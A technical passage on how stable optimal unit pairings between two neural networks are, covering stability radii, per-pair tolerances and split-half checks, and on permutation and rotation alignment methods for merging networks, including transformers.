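The radius allows the same error in every entry, although most entries can take more. Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a separate tolerance for each entry. They find the lowest-cost pairing that drops the entry if the best pairing uses it, or uses it if the best pairing doesn't, and calculate how much more that pairing costs than the best one. This extra cost is 51 for the four entries in which the best pairing and the runner-up differ, and 157 or 163 for the other five. Dividing by $2n=6$ gives tolerances of 8.5 for those four entries and about 26 or 27 for the rest. Because of the division, the best pairing stays optimal even if all the entries change at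 once, each by up to its tolerance. Any other pairing differs from the best one in at most $2n$ entries, and the extra cost calculated for each of those entries is no greater than that pairing's own extra cost, so their tolerances cannot add up to more than that pairing's extra cost.

Each tolerance limits how far a cost can change in one direction only. The best pairing stays the same if a cost it includes falls by any amount or a cost it leaves out rises by any amount, since both changes favour the current pairing.

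Neither method is always better. If every entry may be off by 12, only the radius guarantees the pairing. If the entry in row 2, column 3 may be off by 25 and all others by 8, only the separate tolerances do. The separate tolerances also leave some room for error unused, because with errors of 8.5 in the four critical entries the runner-up still costs 51 − 34 = 17 more than the best pairing. Michael and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation on the shifted matrix, adding the new tolerances to the old, until no room remains. Their table of final results still lists 8.5 for the four entries, but the procedure as they define it gives 12.75, the same as the radius.

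### Finding the radius with a graph on the rows

We can find the stability radius without listing every rival pairing, which would be impossible for 512 units. *Calculation of stability radii for combinatorial optimization problems* (Chakravarti and Wagelmans, 1998) showed that, for a broad class of problems, the radius can be found in polynomial time if the optimum can. For assignment, the radius is half the lowest mean weight of any cycle in a certain graph.

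The nodes of the graph are the rows. An arc from row $i$ to row $l$ represents pairing row $i$ with row $l$'s current column, and its weight is the resulting change in row $i$'s cost, $c_{i,\pi(l)}-c_{i,\pi(i)}$. Any other pairing corresponds to one or more cycles, and its extra cost is the total weight of their arcs. For a single cycle of $k$ arcs, the extra cost divided by $2k$ is half the mean arc weight. With several cycles, the ratio for the whole pairing is a weighted average of the ratios for its cycles, so at least one cycle has a ratio no larger than that of the whole pairing.

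In the three-row example, moving row 1 to row 3's column would add 33 − 15 = 18 to the total, and moving row 3 to row 1's column would add 42 − 9 = 33. The cycle formed by these two moves has a mean weight of (18 + 33)/2 = 25.5, half of which is 12.75.

Richard Karp's algorithm finds the lowest mean without listing the cycles. Choose any starting row, and let $T_m(v)$ be the lowest weight of a walk of exactly $m$ arcs from there to row $v$, with repeated rows allowed and $T_m(v)=\infty$ if no such walk exists. With $m$ running from 0 to $n-1$, the lowest mean is then

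$$\min_{v}\Big[\max_{m<n}\ \frac{T_n(v)-T_m(v)}{n-m}\Big].$$

*Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (2025) gives this formula and shows how to recover the cycle by storing the previous node of each walk and tracing the walk back.

Starting from row 1 of the example, the cheapest walks to row 3 with one, two and three arcs have weights 18, 157 and 69. The value for row 3 is the larger of (69 − 18)/2 = 25.5 and (69 − 157)/1 = −88. Rows 1 and 2 give 130 and 33, so the minimum over the rows is 25.5, as before. Tracing back from row 3 gives the walk 1, 3, 1, 3, so rows 1 and 3 are the pair at risk.

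Extending the walks by one arc takes one pass over all the arcs of the graph, and there are $n$ passes. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) gives the running time as the number of arcs times the number of nodes, which is of order $n^3$ here because every row has an arc to every other. That is manageable for 512 units, but 32,768 latents would take about $3.5\times10^{13}$ steps. A randomised algorithm in *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (2023) takes time of order $n^2$ on such a graph, apart from logarithmic factors.

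### Forcing or forbidding one pair

Because the radius covers the whole pairing, a few weak pairs can make it tiny. Suppose 510 of 512 units have clear counterparts, and the remaining two in each network resemble no unit in the other. Swapping their partners hardly changes the total cost, so both the gap and the radius are close to zero even though the other 510 pairs are secure.

Testing one pair at a time avoids this problem. To test a pair in the best pairing, one forbids it and solves the problem again. The total rises by the amount that the pair's cost could increase, with all other costs fixed, before the pair drops out. To test any other pair, one forces it into the pairing, and the total rises by the amount that the pair's cost would have to fall before it could enter. The results for the three-row example are below, with stars marking the best pairing.

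| Extra cost of forcing or forbidding | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 163 | 51 | 51★ |
| Row 2 | 157★ | 157 | 163 |
| Row 3 | 157 | 51★ | 51 |

Row 2's partner is much more secure than the partners of rows 1 and 3. The smallest starred number always equals the optimality gap, because the second-best pairing must leave out at least one of the chosen pairs.

A program can compute all these numbers without solving $n^2$ new problems. If row $i$ is moved to row $l$'s column, row $l$ must move to another column, and the shortest path from $l$ back to $i$ in the graph gives the lowest-cost way to do this. The extra cost is the weight of the new arc plus the length of that path. Using the reduced costs as arc weights keeps every cycle's total the same and leaves no arc negative, so the whole table can be computed with one run of Dijkstra's algorithm per row, in time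 of order $n^3$. The cost of forbidding a row's pair is the smallest cost of forcing that row into another column, as the table confirms.

These numbers apply to one change at a time. The cost of row 1's pair can rise by 51 on its own, but if the costs of row 1's and row 3's pairs both rise by 26, the total reaches 81, which is more than the runner-up's 80. When every entry can be wrong at once, the limit for a single pair comes from applying the radius formula only to the rivals that leave out that pair. Four rivals leave out row 2's pair, and the lowest of their limits is 30.17, so row 2 keeps column 1 as long as every error is below that. Rows 1 and 3 can lose their partners once errors pass 12.75.

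On a large matrix, finding the smallest error that can break one particular pair is harder than finding the overall radius. A simple but weak lower bound is the increase in total cost from forbidding the pair, divided by $2n$. With 512 units, if forbidding a pair raises the total cost by 0.5, the bound guarantees that the pair stays matched only for errors up to about 0.0005.

### Random errors are kinder than the worst case

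The radius covers the worst case, in which every error reduces the best pairing's advantage over a rival. Sampling errors rarely all have this effect. If they are independent with standard deviation $s$, the difference in total cost between the best pairing and a rival with $k$ changed rows has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2k}$. For $k=100$ that is about $14s$, whereas worst-case errors of size $s$ would shift the difference by $200s$.

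Suppose each of 512 units has a true correlation of 0.4 with its counterpart and zero with every other unit. A pairing that changes $k$ rows then has a total correlation $0.4k$ lower than the true pairing, so the radius is $0.4k/2k=0.2$. With 10,000 inputs, the errors in the measured correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the largest of the 262,144 errors is probably about 0.05. That is well inside the radius, so matching on the measured correlations gives the true pairing.

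With 400 inputs, the largest error is probably around 0.24, and the guarantee no longer holds. But for two units to exchange partners, the errors in four entries would have to add up to 0.8, which is eight times the standard deviation of their sum. If the errors are roughly normal, the pairing is still almost certain to be right.

Units without counterparts are a different matter. Friedlander starts from an arbitrary matrix of true costs, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every entry, and asks how large the stability radius of the noisy matrix is. For every $t>0$,

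$$P(r\ge st)\ \ge\ \exp\!\big(-2tB_n-2(n-1)t^2\big),\qquad B_n=\sqrt{2(n-1)\ln n!}.$$

At any fixed confidence level, this guarantees a radius of order $s/(n\sqrt{\log n})$ for any true costs, even those with exact ties, because the noise almost always separates the pairings by at least a small amount.

The proof is geometric. The cost matrices for which a given pairing is optimal form a cone, and those for which it also stays optimal under errors of size up to $u$ form the same cone shifted inward. Friedlander calculates how the shift changes the Gaussian probability of each cone and adds up the results for all $n!$ cones.

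In the worst case, all pairings have the same true cost, for example because no two units are related. For large $n$, the radius then approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean $s/(2B_n)$.

| Units | $B_n$ | Mean radius | Radius guaranteed with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,657 | $3.0\times10^{-4}\,s$ | $1.5\times10^{-5}\,s$ |
| 32,768 | 142,000 | $3.5\times10^{-6}\,s$ | $1.8\times10^{-7}\,s$ |

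With 10,000 inputs, $s$ is about 0.01, so the mean radius for 512 unrelated units is about 3 millionths. The highest correlation in each row of their correlation matrix is around 0.03, and half precision rounds numbers of that size by up to 8 millionths. Storing the matrix in half precision could therefore change the pairing.

The theorem covers errors added after the noise, so it does not guarantee that the noisy matrix gives the true pairing. The radii in the table are thousands of times smaller than the noise. When all true costs are equal, there is no true pairing to recover, and two independent samples produce unrelated random pairings that agree on one unit on average, regardless of the layer's width.

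Measured correlations also do not fully meet the theorem's conditions. They must lie between −1 and 1, while Gaussian values have no such limits, and the errors in one row are dependent because they all involve the same unit's activations. Friedlander allows dependent Gaussian errors if their covariance matrix is invertible, but $s^2$ is then the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix, which may be far below the typical squared error. For independent uniform noise, the known guarantee is only of order $s/n^3$, and it is not known whether this can be improved.

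### How different near-optimal pairings are

A small radius means that another pairing is nearly as good as the best one, but the two might differ in only two rows or in all of them. When the costs are purely random, the number of rows that differ depends on the distribution of the costs.

Aldous (2000), in *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem*, studied an $n \times n$ matrix of independent, exponentially distributed costs with mean 1. As $n$ grows, the expected total of the best pairing approaches $\zeta(2)=1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots\approx1.645$. If a pairing differs from the best one in at least a fixed share of rows on average, its expected total stays above this limit by a fixed amount. Almost optimal pairings therefore match the best one in nearly every row. Aldous also proved that, even though these costs are pure noise, half the rows get their lowest-cost column in the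 limit, a quarter get their second lowest and an eighth their third lowest.

*On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (Chatterjee and Ray, 2024) covers a wider class of independent non-negative costs, including uniform ones. It considers pairings whose total cost is within a constant times $1/n$ of the best, a margin comparable to the cost of a single typical pair when costs are exponential. With high probability, the number of such pairings that all differ from one another in more than a fixed share of rows, say 5%, is at most a bound that does not grow with $n$. The near-optimal pairings therefore form a limited number of clusters. Chatterjee and Ray think that Aldous's methods might show that a single cluster is enough for exponential costs.

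They use this result to show that the best pairing is stable when a new random draw replaces one cost. For all but a small share of the $n^2$ possible replacements, the new best pairings again fall into a limited number of clusters. A more direct argument is that the replacement can change the pairing only if the old or the new best pairing uses that entry, and each does so with probability $1/n$. With 512 rows, at least 99.6% of replacements on average leave the pairing unchanged. However, new inputs change every entry at once, so this stability does not carry over to a new sample.

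With Gaussian costs, by contrast, many very different pairings have totals close to the best in relative terms. Mordant and Segers (2020) prove this in *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* by showing that the best total varies little enough from one random matrix to another for a general theorem of Chatterjee's to apply. In their proof, they go through the rows in order and give each one the best column still free. For large $n$, even this simple rule gives a total close to the best in relative terms.

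The contrast comes from how much better the best entry in a row is than the next. Among 512 exponential costs, the second lowest is on average about twice the lowest. Among 512 standard Gaussian values, the highest is typically about 3.0 and the second highest about 2.7, so choosing the second highest lowers the value by only about a tenth. Correlations between unrelated units are roughly Gaussian, so for units without counterparts, many quite different pairings have almost the same average similarity.

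### Checking a pairing by matching again

A direct check for a particular pair of networks is to repeat the matching with different data and a different measure and see which units are matched as before.

1. Match the units using all the inputs, and calculate the cost of forbidding each pair.
2. Split the inputs at random into two halves, build a separate cost matrix from each half and match the units twice. Repeat this with, say, 50 different splits. For each unit of A, count how often the two halves give it the same partner.
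3. Match the units again with a second cost that uses different information, such as weights if the first cost used activations.
4. Report the results for each pair separately.

Comparing two halves is safer than the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original inputs with replacement. Suppose two unrelated units happen to have a correlation of 0.15 on the original 400 inputs. Their correlations in the bootstrap samples will centre on 0.15 instead of zero, so the algorithm may pair them repeatedly. Two halves have no inputs in common, so a chance correlation in one is unlikely to appear in the other. However, halving the data makes the errors in the correlations about 1.4 times as large, so the comparison somewhat understates the stability of the pairing made from all the inputs.

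Related observations should stay in the same half of the split. For convolutional networks, this means assigning whole images to each half instead of individual positions within them, and for language models, whole documents instead of single tokens. Otherwise, the two halves contain nearly the same data, and their results agree too easily.

The second cost tests whether the pairing depends on the measure, which adding more inputs cannot do. Even dividing by the norms can change the best pairing. But two measures calculated from the same activations share sampling errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a measure based on activations and one based on weights.

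The results for three units might look like this:

| Unit of A | Partner in B | Similarity | Cost of forbidding the pair | Splits in which the halves agree | Partner under the second cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 50 of 50 | 17 |
| 2 | 240 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 27 of 50 | 311 |
| 3 | 88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0 of 50 | 402 |

Unit 1 has a stable match. Forbidding the current pair for either unit 2 or unit 3 barely raises the total cost, but for different reasons. If the halves always match unit 2 with either unit 240 or unit 311, network B probably has two units that fit it about equally well, and it is best to report both. Unit 3 has a low similarity and a different partner each time, as expected if it is matched only because the algorithm must assign it a partner.

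An average over the layer would hide these differences. If 400 of 512 units always keep their partner and the other 112 never do, the average agreement is 78%, but it is also 78% if every unit keeps its partner in 78% of the splits. One can trust 400 of the pairs completely in the first case, while every pair is somewhat doubtful in the second.

The check is quick for ordinary layers, since matching 512 units takes milliseconds. For SAEs with 32,768 latents, each matching takes two to three minutes, so 50 splits would take three to five hours, plus the time to build 100 cost matrices. All of this keeps both networks fixed, so it cannot show whether newly trained networks would learn the same units.

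## Aligning every layer of two networks

To line up network B with network A, one needs a permutation $P_\ell$ for each hidden layer $\ell$ of B. A network with $L$ weight matrices has $L-1$ hidden layers. Its inputs and outputs keep their order, so $P_0$ and $P_L$ are identity matrices. Each weight matrix joins two layers, so reordering both layers rearranges its columns as well as its rows:

$$W'_\ell=P_\ell W^B_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top,\qquad b'_\ell=P_\ell b^B_\ell .$$

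B computes the same function whatever the permutations are. The methods below differ in how they choose them.

### Activation matching

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations of every hidden layer in matrices $Z^A_\ell$ and $Z^B_\ell$, with one row per unit and one column per input.
2. For each hidden layer, compute the similarity matrix $Z^A_\ell (Z^B_\ell)^\top$, or the matching table of correlations.
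3. Solve one assignment problem per layer to get $P_\ell$.
4. Apply the formula above to all of B's weights and biases.

Reordering the units in one layer leaves the activations of the other layers unchanged, so one can match the layers in any order or all at once, and a mistake in one layer does not carry over to the next.

Matching each layer independently also discards some evidence. If two units in a layer respond almost identically but feed different units in the layer above, activation matching can barely distinguish them, although comparing their outgoing weights would tell them apart.

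### The joint problem for weights

Weight matching looks for the permutations that bring all of B's weights as close as possible to A's in squared distance, which again amounts to maximising an inner product. Write $\langle X,Y\rangle$ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of two matrices. Leaving out biases, Ainsworth and colleagues maximise

$$\langle W^A_1,P_1W^B_1\rangle+\langle W^A_2,P_2W^B_2P_1^\top\rangle+\dots+\langle W^A_L,W^B_LP_{L-1}^\top\rangle .$$

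With one hidden layer, $P_1$ is the only permutation, and solving a single assignment problem gives the exact answer. With two hidden layers, the middle term contains both $P_1$ and $P_2$, so the problem can't be written with a fixed cost matrix.

The joint problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for every case would also yield fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, which is already known to be NP-hard. The task in that problem is to place $n$ factories on $n$ sites to minimise the sum of flow times distance over all pairs of factories. In matrix form, the task is to minimise $\langle PCP^\top,D\rangle$ over permutation matrices $P$, where $C$ holds the flows and $D$ the distances.

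The quadratic problem uses the same permutation on both sides of $C$, whereas weight matching may use two different ones, $P$ and $Q$. Ainsworth and colleagues make them equal by adding a large number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $C$ and subtracting it from the diagonal of $D$. The objective to be minimized then includes $-\lambda^2$ times the number of rows on which $P$ and $Q$ match. If $\lambda$ exceeds $5n$ times the largest entry of either table, only solutions with $P=Q$ can be optimal, and the problem reduces to the original factory problem plus a constant. If a network's first and last weight matrices are zero, its weight-matching objective has only the middle term, so an algorithm that always solved weight matching would also solve the quadratic problem.

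### Improving one layer at a time

If one holds every permutation except $P_\ell$ fixed, only two terms of the objective can change, those for the weights into and out of layer $\ell$. Two identities bring $P_\ell$ to the front of each term:

$$\langle X,PY\rangle=\langle P,XY^\top\rangle,\qquad \langle X,YP^\top\rangle=\langle P,X^\top Y\rangle .$$

On the left of the first identity, each row of $X$ meets the row of $Y$ that $P$ assigns to it. The matrix $XY^\top$ lists the inner products of all possible pairs of rows, and $P$ picks out the same ones. The second identity does this for columns. Taking $Y=W^B_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top$ in the first and $Y=P_{\ell+1}W^B_{\ell+1}$ in the second turns the two terms into $\langle P_\ell,S_\ell\rangle$, where $S_\ell$ is the similarity matrix already introduced for incoming and outgoing weights together:

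$$S_\ell=W^A_\ell P_{\ell-1}(W^B_\ell)^\top+(W^A_{\ell+1})^\top P_{\ell+1}W^B_{\ell+1}.$$

Matching the units of one hidden layer, with the neighbouring layers' permutations held fixed, is an ordinary assignment problem. The algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues starts with the units of every layer in their original order. It goes through the hidden layers in random order, solves each layer's assignment problem using its neighbours' current permutations, and repeats until a full pass changes nothing. This is a form of coordinate descent, which improves one variable at a time.

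One of their examples shows why repeated passes matter. Two networks, A and B, each have one input, two hidden layers of two units, one output and no activation function. With the example's small constant set to 0.1, A has first-layer weights (1, 1.1), a middle matrix with 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and output weights (1, 0). B has the same first layer, a middle matrix with 0 and 1 on its diagonal, and output weights (0, 1). A returns $x$ through the first unit of each hidden layer and B returns $1.1x$ through the second, so the two units in each of B's hidden layers should swap places.

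| Step | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Original order | Original order | 2.31 |
| Update layer 1 | Original order | Original order | 2.31 |
| Update layer 2 | Original order | Swapped | 3.21 |
| Update layer 1 again | Swapped | Swapped | 4.20 |

The first update leaves layer 1 alone, because swapping it would lower the total by 0.11. Once layer 2 has been swapped, the outgoing weights make it better to swap layer 1 as well. A method that works upwards from the input and compares only incoming weights never makes either swap. Averaging the two networks after that matching gives about $0.55x$, whereas the final order in the table gives $1.05x$. The difference can be just as large on real networks. When Ainsworth and colleagues limited their algorithm to one pass, an averaged pair of ResNet50s classified about 7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared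 with 51% after convergence.

On a graphics processor of the time, the alignment converged in 3 seconds for a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units and in 33 seconds for ResNet50.

### Where coordinate descent stops

No update can lower the total, because the current permutation is always among the candidates. There are finitely many combinations of permutations, so the algorithm must stop if every change raises the total. The published proof assumes that every change does, but a tie can leave the total the same. For example, if a layer has two dead units, the solver may return a different pairing with the same total, and the algorithm could in principle cycle among equally good solutions forever. Accepting a new permutation only when it raises the total by more than a small tolerance prevents this.

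At the stopping point, no single layer can do better on its own. Changing two layers together might still help. Suppose A has first-layer weights (0, 1), the identity as its middle matrix and output weights (0, 1). B is a copy of A with both hidden layers reversed, so its weights are (1, 0), the identity and (1, 0). The total inner products are:

| | Layer 2 as it is | Layer 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|
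| Layer 1 as it is | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 1 swapped | 1 | 4 |

Swapping both layers recovers A exactly, with a total of 4. But from the original order, swapping only one layer lowers the total from 2 to 1, so the algorithm keeps the original order. The result can also depend on which layer is updated first. If only layer 2 is swapped at the start, updating layer 1 first leads to a total of 4, while updating layer 2 first leads back to 2.

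It is therefore worth running the algorithm several times with different layer orders and starting permutations, and keeping the run with the highest total. The totals can be compared without data, but if data are available, the result of activation matching can be used as one of the starting permutations.

### Residual connections and convolutions

In many architectures, some layers must share the same unit order. A residual connection adds a block's input $z$ to its output $f(z)$, coordinate by coordinate, so both must be in the same order. The next block adds its output to the same running sum, known as the residual stream. The same permutation therefore applies to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, until a shortcut with its own weight matrix allows the order to change.

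The similarity matrix for this shared permutation has one term for each of those matrices. The problem remains an assignment problem as long as each block has its own hidden layer between reading from the stream and writing to it, as blocks in standard residual networks do. If a matrix read from the stream and wrote directly back to it, it would become $PWP^\top$, and the problem for $P$ alone would be quadratic again.

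In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) avoid the shared permutation by letting the two branches of a residual connection order their units differently. They put the matrix $P_{\text{out}}P_{\text{in}}^\top$ on the shortcut to convert one order into the other. The network still computes the same function, but the shortcut is no longer a plain copy, so averaging this network with another also requires averaging the shortcut matrices.

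In a convolutional layer, a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels. These weights move together when the channels are reordered, so the similarity matrix sums over all nine positions. When a convolutional layer feeds into a fully connected layer, each channel takes up a block of columns in the next weight matrix, and the whole block must move with the channel. A channel with 7 × 7 positions takes up 49 columns.

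Normalisation layers and depthwise convolutions add further conditions. Batch normalisation stores a scale, a shift, a mean and a variance for each channel, and these must move with the channel. Group normalisation divides the channels into groups by position, so an arbitrary reordering changes the network's function. Depthwise convolutions apply each filter to a single channel, which ties the order of the output channels to that of the input channels. Ainsworth and colleagues attribute their method's failure on ConvNeXt, an image model that relies on depthwise convolutions, to the resulting shortage of permutations.

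### Attention heads

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, alternate feed-forward layers with attention layers. The hidden units of a feed-forward layer can be permuted as usual. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own matrices for turning the stream into queries, keys and values. Inner products between queries and keys determine how much each position in the text or image draws on the values at other positions, and an output matrix writes the result back to the stream.

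A multi-head attention layer adds up its heads' contributions, so the heads can come in any order. Within a head, the coordinates of the queries and keys can be reordered together, and so can those of the values along with the matching part of the output matrix. But a coordinate cannot move to another head, because each head computes its own inner products. Stacking all the heads and solving a single large assignment problem will usually mix coordinates from different heads and change the function. Rinaldi and colleagues call this head contamination.

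TransFusion first pairs the attention heads of the two networks, then matches the coordinates within each pair. Because it has to compare heads before their coordinates have been matched, it uses the singular values of each head's matrices, which don't change when rows or columns are reordered. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions. The cost of pairing two heads is the distance between their lists of singular values, summed over queries, keys and values. The method solves one small assignment problem to pair the heads, then another for each pair to match the coordinates.

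Singular values ignore direction, so two heads that read entirely different features can have identical ones. An alternative cost comes from solving the inner problem for every pair of heads and using the best weight similarity found. Rinaldi and colleagues tried this while transferring the effects of fine-tuning from one version of an image model to another. On satellite images, matching by singular values gave a gain of 4.95 percentage points, leaving the heads in their original order gave 2.22, and the exhaustive comparison gave 1.32. They attribute the exhaustive comparison's weaker result to head contamination, but the method as they describe it keeps heads whole. It seems more likely that the heads with the closest weights do not always do the same job.

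### Rotations and other symmetries

Parts of a transformer allow much more than reordering without changing the network's output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) traces one such symmetry to RMSNorm, a normalisation layer that divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. An orthogonal matrix $O$ rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so applying it before or after the division gives the same result. One can therefore rotate the entire residual stream, provided every matrix that writes to the stream includes the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation. Any learned per-coordinate scale must first be folded into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, has the same symmetry once the preceding weights absorb that subtraction.

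Hidden feed-forward units cannot be rotated freely like the residual stream, because their activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating a vector and then applying ReLU generally gives a different result from applying ReLU first. It therefore makes sense to ask which hidden unit of B corresponds to unit 7 of A, even though coordinate 7 of the residual stream may have no single counterpart.

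To align the stream, Theus and colleagues collect the weights along it in matrices $R^A$ and $R^B$ and find the orthogonal matrix $O$ that minimises the squared distance between $R^A$ and $R^BO$. This is the Procrustes problem, which has a closed-form solution and so needs no assignment solver. If $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $(R^B)^\top R^A$, then $O=UV^\top$. They still align the feed-forward layers with permutations, which they compute from a similarity matrix that uses $O$ in place of the neighbouring permutations.

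Within an attention head, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and the key matrix by the transposed inverse of $M$ leaves the inner products of queries and keys unchanged. The value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way without affecting the head's output. Theus and colleagues therefore compare heads using the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices, which these changes don't affect. This comparison keeps the information about directions that singular values discard, but it requires the two networks' residual streams to be aligned.

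Tests on small image transformers measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the endpoints' level along the straight line between two networks' weights. The barrier kept falling over five rounds of weight matching when the residual stream could rotate, but further rounds brought no significant improvement when the stream could only be reordered.

### More than two networks

The simplest way to align many networks is to match each one to the same reference. In *DeepWeightFlow*, Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026) align sets of 100 trained networks this way before training a model to generate new weights. But the result depends on the reference. If networks B and C share a feature that the reference, A, lacks, their units for that feature have no proper match in A and may end up in different positions.

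Matching every pair of networks separately can also give inconsistent results, since going from A to B and then from B to C may pair units differently from going straight from A to C. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that most evidence concerns separate pairs, and a good permutation for each pair does not guarantee that one permutation per network will suit all pairs at once. They found the first signs that this may be possible in groups of three networks, where alignment improved as the networks became wider.

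Ainsworth and colleagues' MergeMany algorithm aligns each network in turn to the average of the others, repeating until nothing changes. Aligning network $i$ to this average maximises its total inner product with the other networks. That total is the only part of the sum of inner products over all pairs that depends on the order of network $i$'s units, so each step raises the sum or leaves it unchanged. They ran the algorithm on as many as 32 networks.

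Guan aligned each of his ten training runs to an average that included that run. This slightly favours the run's existing order, because a vector's inner product with itself is at least as large as with any reordering of itself. In both versions, the first averages blend unrelated units, so starting from networks already aligned to a single reference might work better.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes a method that aligns all the networks together without a reference network. The method gives each network a permutation into a shared space and matches any two networks through that space, so mapping from A to B to C always agrees with mapping from A directly to C. It uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation. Optimizing each approximation over doubly stochastic matrices is an assignment problem.

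### Relaxed methods

Coordinate descent chooses a definite pairing for a layer even while the neighbouring layers are still paired incorrectly. Relaxed methods delay that choice by first working with matrices that are not permutations.

Sinkhorn's method turns any table of positive numbers into a doubly stochastic matrix by rescaling the rows to sum to 1, then the columns, and so on. Starting from the rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), the first row rescaling gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), and the process converges to (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Every step is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the original numbers to reduce the loss of the averaged network. However, a soft matrix blends units. Theus and colleagues found that soft permutations often improved the network halfway between A and B, but that the transformed B generally no longer computed its original function.

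A straight-through estimator keeps the permutations exact. Theus and colleagues store an unrestricted matrix for each layer and use the Hungarian algorithm at every step to find the nearest permutation. They measure the loss with that permutation but apply the gradient to the unrestricted matrix, as if the rounding had not happened. Ainsworth and colleagues got their best results with a version of this method, but it needed far more computation.

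Such training depends heavily on its starting point. The image transformers of Theus and colleagues reached a barrier of zero within one or two passes over the training data when training started from weight matching, but still had a barrier after fifteen passes when it did not. Training mainly refined the rotation of the residual stream and left the permutations of heads and hidden units essentially as weight matching had set them.

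Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, avoid gradients altogether. Working from input to output, they compute a layer's similarity matrix $S$ and its best permutation $\hat P$. They then raise the singular values of $\hat P^\top S$ to the power $\tau$, call the result $M_\tau$, and pass on

$$\hat P\,\big[\tau M_\tau+(1-\tau)I\big]$$

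to the neighbouring layers in place of a permutation. At $\tau=1$ this is just $S$, so the neighbours receive all the similarities instead of a decision. At $\tau=0$ it is $\hat P$. The method uses $\tau=1$, 0.5 and 0 in turn and finishes with ordinary weight matching. Anyone who implements it should use the formula for $S_\ell$ given earlier, because the paper puts $P_{\ell-1}$ on the wrong side of $W^B_\ell$.

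They tested it on neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. For independently trained pairs, images from the averaged network scored 14.4 decibels (higher is better), compared with 11.1 after weight matching and 6.2 without alignment. Activation matching scored 16.2, but it requires input data. The result is sensitive to the schedule, with the score falling to 12.9 with two values of $\tau$ and 13.5 with five.

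Horioka and colleagues attribute the weakness of weight matching to bad local optima, but their small numerical example does not show one. The pairing they call correct has a total inner product of −1, and a single update of weight matching raises it to 62. The two sets of weights are not similar under that pairing, so the algorithm correctly moves away from it.

### Checking the code with a shuffled copy

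The quick shuffle test for solvers extends to whole networks. The correct alignment between a network and a shuffled copy of it is known, unlike the correct alignment between two independently trained networks.

1. Copy a trained network and reorder each hidden layer with a random permutation $Q_\ell$, within the limits that the architecture sets.
2. Run the original and the copy on the same inputs. Their outputs should agree up to rounding error. If they don't, the code has probably left something behind, such as a bias, the statistics of a normalisation layer or a block of columns after a convolution.
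3. Align the copy to the original without giving the algorithm $Q_\ell$.
4. Check that each recovered permutation undoes the shuffle, so that $P_\ell Q_\ell$ is the identity, and that the weights and outputs match the original's.

If the weights are recovered but a few units are out of place, those units are probably identical or dead. If many units are wrong even though step 2 succeeded, the search may have stopped too early, as in the two-layer example above, and trying other starting orders may help. This seems to be rare in wide networks. Ainsworth and colleagues recovered random shuffles exactly within three or four passes, and Horioka and colleagues found that weight matching restored every unit of a five-layer network, two image classifiers and their NeRFs.

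Step 2 is also worth repeating after aligning two independently trained networks, by comparing the reordered B with the original B. When Rinaldi and colleagues applied two earlier methods to image transformers, the reordered B had a high loss, which shows that the reordering itself had changed the function the network computes.

Passing the test is weak evidence of how a method will do on harder cases, since every unit of a shuffled copy has an exact match. Horioka and colleagues also ran OT4P, a gradient-based method that relaxes permutations to orthogonal matrices. At one setting, it put 99% of a shuffled NeRF's units back in place. On independently trained NeRFs, the same setting scored 6.1 decibels, no better than averaging without alignment.

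## What alignment does for averaging networks

Alignment leaves the function of each network unchanged, so it makes a difference only when one combines their weights. The usual test is to average them. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ list all the weights and biases of networks A and B. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the network with weights $(1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B$ moves in a straight line from A to B. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on this line above the average of the two ends:

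$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\ \mathcal L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(\theta_A)+\mathcal L(\theta_B)\big).$$

Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Some papers subtract $(1-\lambda)\mathcal L(\theta_A)+\lambda\mathcal L(\theta_B)$ instead, which gives the same barrier when A and B have equal loss. Others measure the drop in accuracy. The barrier usually peaks near the midpoint, so many papers report results only for the network halfway between A and B.

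Unit order can have a large effect on the average of two networks. Suppose A has two inputs and two hidden ReLU units. Unit 1 receives the first input and has outgoing weight 1, and unit 2 receives the second input and has outgoing weight −1, so A computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Let B be a copy of A with the two units swapped. At each position the outgoing weights are 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the midpoint network outputs zero for every input. If B's units are put back in A's order, every network on the line between A and B is identical to A.

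### The permutation conjecture

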